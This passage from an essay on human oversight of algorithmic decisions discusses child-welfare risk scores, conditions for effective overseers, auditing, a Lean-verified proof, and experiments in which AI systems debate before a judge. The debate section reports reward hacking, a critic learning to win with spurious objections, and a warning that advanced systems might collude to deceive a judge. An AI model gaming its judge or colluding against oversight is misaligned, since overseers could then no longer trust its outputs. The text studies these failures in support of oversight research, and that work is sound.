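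Green therefore considers the requirement worse than useless. It makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable because a person makes the final decision, so the agency feels less need to ask whether it should use the algorithm at all. If something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who failed to intervene. Jabbour's later results support the first part of this argument, but the second part is a political claim about how agencies behave, which no experiment on diagnosis or apartment prices could confirm.

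The Colorado trial is the best evidence against Green's argument. The workers were professionals making real decisions, they could disregard the score, and their use of it seems to have made children safer. Their decisions also appear to have been better than those based on the score alone would have been. Green's evidence came largely from experiments with much lower stakes, often on people who had nothing to add to the system's advice.

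But the trial shows that people can work well with a reasonably good score, and Green worries most about bad ones. Nobody tested whether the Colorado teams would notice a deliberately biased score, and doing so with real families would have been wrong. Although the reply refutes the claim that human oversight never works, it does not justify a law that assumes oversight will work.

Green would keep human oversight, but an agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and produce evidence that people make better decisions with it and can oversee it as planned. The agency could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved its case. The Colorado county could have made a respectable case, with its trial as evidence.

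Most agencies could not produce this kind of evidence themselves. Grimon and Mills needed 17 months, thousands of children and access to a whole state's hospital records, and the result for injuries still fell short of the usual standard of proof. A small county would have to rely on evidence from a larger one, where the families, workers and version of the score might all be different. Even a county with excellent evidence would need someone to notice the apartment with three bathrooms, or the family whose four earlier reports all came from the same former partner.

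## Overseeing a system that knows more than the overseer

A supervisor who notices that one former partner made all four reports can help the family only if she is free to act on it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask what else she needs. They take the main purpose of human oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

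1. She has causal power, meaning that she can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
2. She has epistemic access, meaning that she knows enough about her situation, including what the risks are and what would reduce them.
3. She has self-control, meaning that she can choose any of the actions open to her and carry it out.
4. She has fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to do the job properly.

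These conditions rule out several arrangements that look like oversight. A disconnected stop button gives its owner no causal power. Someone who watches a fleet of driverless cars all day while almost nothing happens will lose concentration however hard she tries. A racist who oversees university admissions may have power, knowledge and concentration, but use them to mark down the applicants he dislikes.

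Sterz and colleagues hold that the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible. So if an agency doesn't tell its staff how a system goes wrong, they oversee it less well and the agency can't fairly blame them.

### Which condition fails first

The Colorado teams couldn't change the model, but they could ignore any score, which gave them all the causal power they needed in a single case. In Allegheny County, a supervisor who disagrees with a score of 18 or more has to follow an override procedure. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must write a report after each override may accept an output because they doubt they could explain their disagreement well enough.

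Self-control may fail when a team is tired or has too many reports to discuss. An overseer who also makes the decisions may have conflicting intentions. Sterz and colleagues imagine a hiring manager who must both prevent unfairness and interview only the best candidates. These goals conflict because the manager can correct an unfair ranking only by inviting people who look less suitable on paper. A supervisor who is short of investigators has a similar motive to accept low scores without question.

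But epistemic access fails first, because the official lacks it before she opens a file. She may not know that a score of 15 means a 14 percent chance of removal. A confidentiality agreement prevents her from learning which facts the model uses. If she closes a report, she may never hear what happened to the child, so she can't learn from her mistakes. Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which lists what overseers should be able to do, mentions understanding a system's output but not its input. The Douglas County caseworkers who thought the score included criminal records misunderstood its input.

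Some of this would be easy to fix. The county could display the percentage more prominently than the score, list the kinds of records the model leaves out, and send each team a yearly summary of what happened to the children in its closed reports. The trial suggests that the teams don't need complete access, since they seem to have made children safer while knowing little about the model.

### Making a decision and correcting one

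In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) distinguishes two kinds of oversight. A "first-degree" overseer takes part in making the decision and can affect its outcome, which Laux calls constitutive oversight. A "second-degree" overseer provides corrective oversight by reviewing a decision that a person or system has already made. At Meta, the moderators who judge whether to remove a post are first-degree overseers, while the Oversight Board, which hears appeals, is a second-degree overseer. In 2022, the Board restored a Facebook post that Meta's partly automated system had removed.

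The supervisor who sees a score on her screen helps make the decision, so she needs to know about the family and what the score adds to what she has read. An auditor who reviews last year's reports doesn't need to know any one family that well. Laux compares a doctor who uses an AI system to choose a treatment with an auditor of the same system. The doctor has to know medicine and how to work with the system, while the auditor may not need a full medical education but does need enough statistics to find biases in the recommendations.

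Corrective oversight comes too late for some mistakes. An agency can't undo an investigator's visit the way a bank can reconsider a loan. Corrective oversight also tends to depend on complaints. A parent may complain about a needless visit, but a two-year-old can't complain that the agency wrongly closed a report about them. The auditor therefore has to look for wrongly closed reports. If 2 percent of closed reports should have led to a visit, a random sample of 150 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of these errors (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰). The auditor then has to recognise it, perhaps from later hospital records.

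Auditors can also have the wrong incentives. Laux notes that an auditor who hopes for repeat business has reason to please the company she audits. He suggests rotating auditors, although each new one then has to learn the system from scratch. Rotation is part of a broader proposal to "institutionalise distrust" by designing oversight on the assumption that overseers will sometimes be incompetent or badly motivated, as democracies do with elections and courts.

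### Dividing the understanding

An agency could divide the work so that auditors understand the system, managers set its thresholds and case officials know the families. Setting a threshold is a value judgement, so it should go to someone with the authority to make it. Together, they might understand everything that matters about a decision, even if none of them fully understands it alone. Hardwig's 99 physicists were in much the same position, except that they published their result together, whereas a single supervisor closes a report.

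Suppose the auditor has found that scores run too high when one separated parent has made repeated reports about the other. She can't close the report, and the supervisor, who can, doesn't know about the risk. Sterz and colleagues allow several people to share responsibility for a risk, but only if each of them individually has the power, knowledge and self-control required. Their definition doesn't cover the responsibility of groups. On their account, neither the auditor nor the supervisor is yet responsible for preventing this mistake, although the agency as a whole has the knowledge and power to do so.

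The auditor could change this by telling the supervisor, "Check whether the earlier reports all came from the same person." The supervisor can act on that without following the statistics behind it. Divided understanding works if the auditors' findings reach the person with the power to act, in time and in words she can use.

An audit can fulfil some duties but not others. A supervisor who reads one file at a time cannot make sure that the system treats groups of families fairly. That duty belongs to the agency, and an auditor can carry it out on the agency's behalf. But the supervisor must consider this family's circumstances herself, and nobody can do that for her by certifying that the scores are accurate on average. She may rely on the auditor's findings about the system if she has some grounds for doing so, such as knowing who did the audit, when, and whether it covered families like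 this one.

Some duties may end up with nobody. For example, a manager may assume that the auditors will report if the scores become less accurate, while the auditors assume that they should test only what the manager asks them to test. Someone should therefore be responsible for knowing who is checking what, and have the power to suspend the system if nobody is checking it.

### A proof that nobody has read

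In mathematics, people can sometimes be sure that a result is right even when no one has followed the reasoning. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found it with Claude, the company's AI system. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take almost seven years to read at 100 pages a day. Alpöge instead released about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

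Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check at the level of the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that Alpöge's proof had passed. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) They had confirmed four things:

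1. The Lean version of the hypothesis says what mathematicians mean by it.
2. The 17 million lines compile without errors.
3. The theorem at the end of them is exactly that version of the hypothesis.
4. Every step is valid.

Only the first of these takes mathematical understanding, and the statement is short enough for experts to examine closely. Computers did the rest. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several checking programs, written by different authors in different programming languages, accepted the proof. An error in one program would matter only if the others shared it. Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check of all 175,187 files, which also found no errors. Rubinstein is also using AI to help write a guide for human readers. The 265-page draft of 22 November still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

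Goldman's novice needs evidence that an expert is competent and honest. Someone who relies on this proof doesn't need that evidence about Alpöge or Claude, because the checkers would have rejected a false step whoever wrote it. She does still have to trust the checkers and the people who read the statement.

The statement needs careful reading. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean would reject any proof of it, so this mistake would do little harm. A statement that is accidentally too easy to prove is more dangerous. If it begins "for every number that is both even and odd", it is true whatever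 comes next, because no such number exists, and Lean will accept a proof of it.

Some statements also take a lot of work to read. Buzzard reports that one formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a famous theorem in algebra, relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and that he has not met anyone who claims to have checked them all carefully. Of 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 came with code that does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not said that the code stated it, but a reader who knew only that a paper had Lean code might have assumed that it did.

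### Why most decisions have no such check

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, call this kind of assurance "verifiability without transparency" and ask when people can get it from a language model. They argue that a check counts as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the model answers. Asking the model whether it is sure doesn't count, because its chance of exposing a false claim is unknown. Checking claims at random against records does count. Suppose a model says that a conference schedule meets all 200 of its requirements, but it breaks 20. An organiser who picks one requirement at random and compares it with the records has a 1 in 10 chance of finding a problem. After 29 such checks, the chance of having found at least one is about 95 percent.

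A good check can also be much easier than redoing the work. To test whether C is the product of two large tables of numbers, A and B, a reviewer can pick a random column r of zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half of the time, so a wrong answer has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing five such tests. But the reviewer can make mistakes too. If she does each test correctly 98 percent of the time, she can count on a correct answer passing all five only about 90 percent of the time (0.98⁵). Zhang and colleagues therefore warn that extra checks protect against false claims but also reject more true ones.

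Their method covers only statements that are definitely true or false. "This family needs an investigator" isn't true or false until someone decides how much risk justifies a visit. Even "this child has a 14 percent chance of removal" is hard to check, because it is compatible with either outcome. There is also no complete list of the facts that might matter, so no checker can confirm that the official has considered them all.

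Some parts of the decision can be checked. A clerk can confirm that the four earlier reports exist, and a program can confirm that the score follows from the formula. Neither check shows that the formula was the right one to use. Australia's Robodebt system would still have sent people false debt demands even if a formal proof had shown that it calculated their average earnings correctly.

People may have other reasons to want understanding even where a perfect check exists. In 2027, STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, will publish a paper only if an author can explain it. Its *Call for Papers* requires a 20- to 30-minute video with each submission. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI tools now let people make progress on important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them. Such authors might be unable to answer basic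 questions about their talks, which matters because researchers attend partly to learn from one another. Authors may use AI in their research and to prepare the video's slides, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

The organisers describe these rules as experiments. A proof checker can establish that a theorem is true, and the rules don't imply otherwise, but applying the proof's ideas to another problem requires someone who understands them. An official has a different reason to understand her decision, because the family may ask her to justify it.

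### Two advisers and a judge

Where no exact check exists, a second adviser may expose the first one's mistakes. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed that two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who knows less than either. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie. A judge who could not have found a flaw herself might recognise it once the other system pointed it out. The judge is in the position of Goldman's novice with two disagreeing experts, and Goldman's worry about skilled debaters also applies.

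Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which one system argues for one answer. In many experiments, they assign it the wrong answer half of the time. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues gave debaters a text that the judge could not see, and found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges more. *Confirmation bias* recounts that, in the same study, judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and so became less accurate. That year Zachary Kenton and colleagues tried debate on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and code. When the debaters had no hidden information, debate did not consistently do better than having the judge answer alone. Some of debate's earlier success may therefore have come from debaters quoting a text the judge needed.

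People did benefit from debate in a more recent experiment without a hidden text. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked members of the public about little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after participants read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of two statements. With a single consultant, it went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change that could easily be due to chance.

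The improvement is real but modest. The debate group started below the 50 percent that guessing would give, and its later score of 57.6 percent is not clearly better than guessing because the group had only about 90 people. Combining the votes of several people who had read the debate, with more weight for the more confident ones, raised accuracy to 65.3 percent. Letting people discuss the question after reading the debate did not raise their accuracy further.

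Debate helped AI judges less reliably. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent after it read the debates, but the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to start from a false belief, its accuracy fell from 13.1 to 8.1 percent, so debate seems to have reinforced that belief. An agency that replaced its human judges with cheap models could lose the benefit of debate.

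Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for the conditions under which AI judges benefit from debate. One model proposes an answer to a programming or logic problem, a critic may agree or disagree with it, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is correct. The table compares this with a model that defends its answer without a critic. The judge's score combines how well it identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. The last two columns show how often the judge had checked the answer for itself, in a sample of its correct verdicts.

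| Debater and judge | Task | Change in judge's score with a critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
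| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The last two judges showed no measurable gain. Their critics were no better than they were at telling right answers from wrong ones. These judges also checked less after a critic responded, and tended to summarise the disagreement instead of working out which side was right. Because the two problems occurred together, the experiment can't show whether either alone would have prevented a gain. Five pairs of models are also too few to establish a general rule. In the first result, a simpler prompt reduced the gain from 14.0 to 7.3 points.

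Where debate did help, it mainly made judges less willing to approve wrong answers. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds changed few verdicts. An organisation that wants this benefit may therefore need only one independent objection to each recommendation.

Developers also use debate to train models, which can teach the debaters the judge's weaknesses. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that debate reduced reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting flaws in the judge's scoring. It also describes another 2026 experiment in which the answers became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Debate could fail completely if the two sides stopped opposing each other, and *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) warns that advanced systems might work together to deceive the judge.

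None of these experiments involved decisions about real families, but a county could try a simple version by having a second system write one objection to each recommendation. "All four earlier reports came from the same former partner" is a good objection because the supervisor can check it against the file. If the objection were "The overall pattern suggests a lower risk", she would have nothing to check and would have to choose between two systems she can't follow. The objections would also help her little if both systems had only the household's past records, because neither would have information about bruises a teacher saw that morning.
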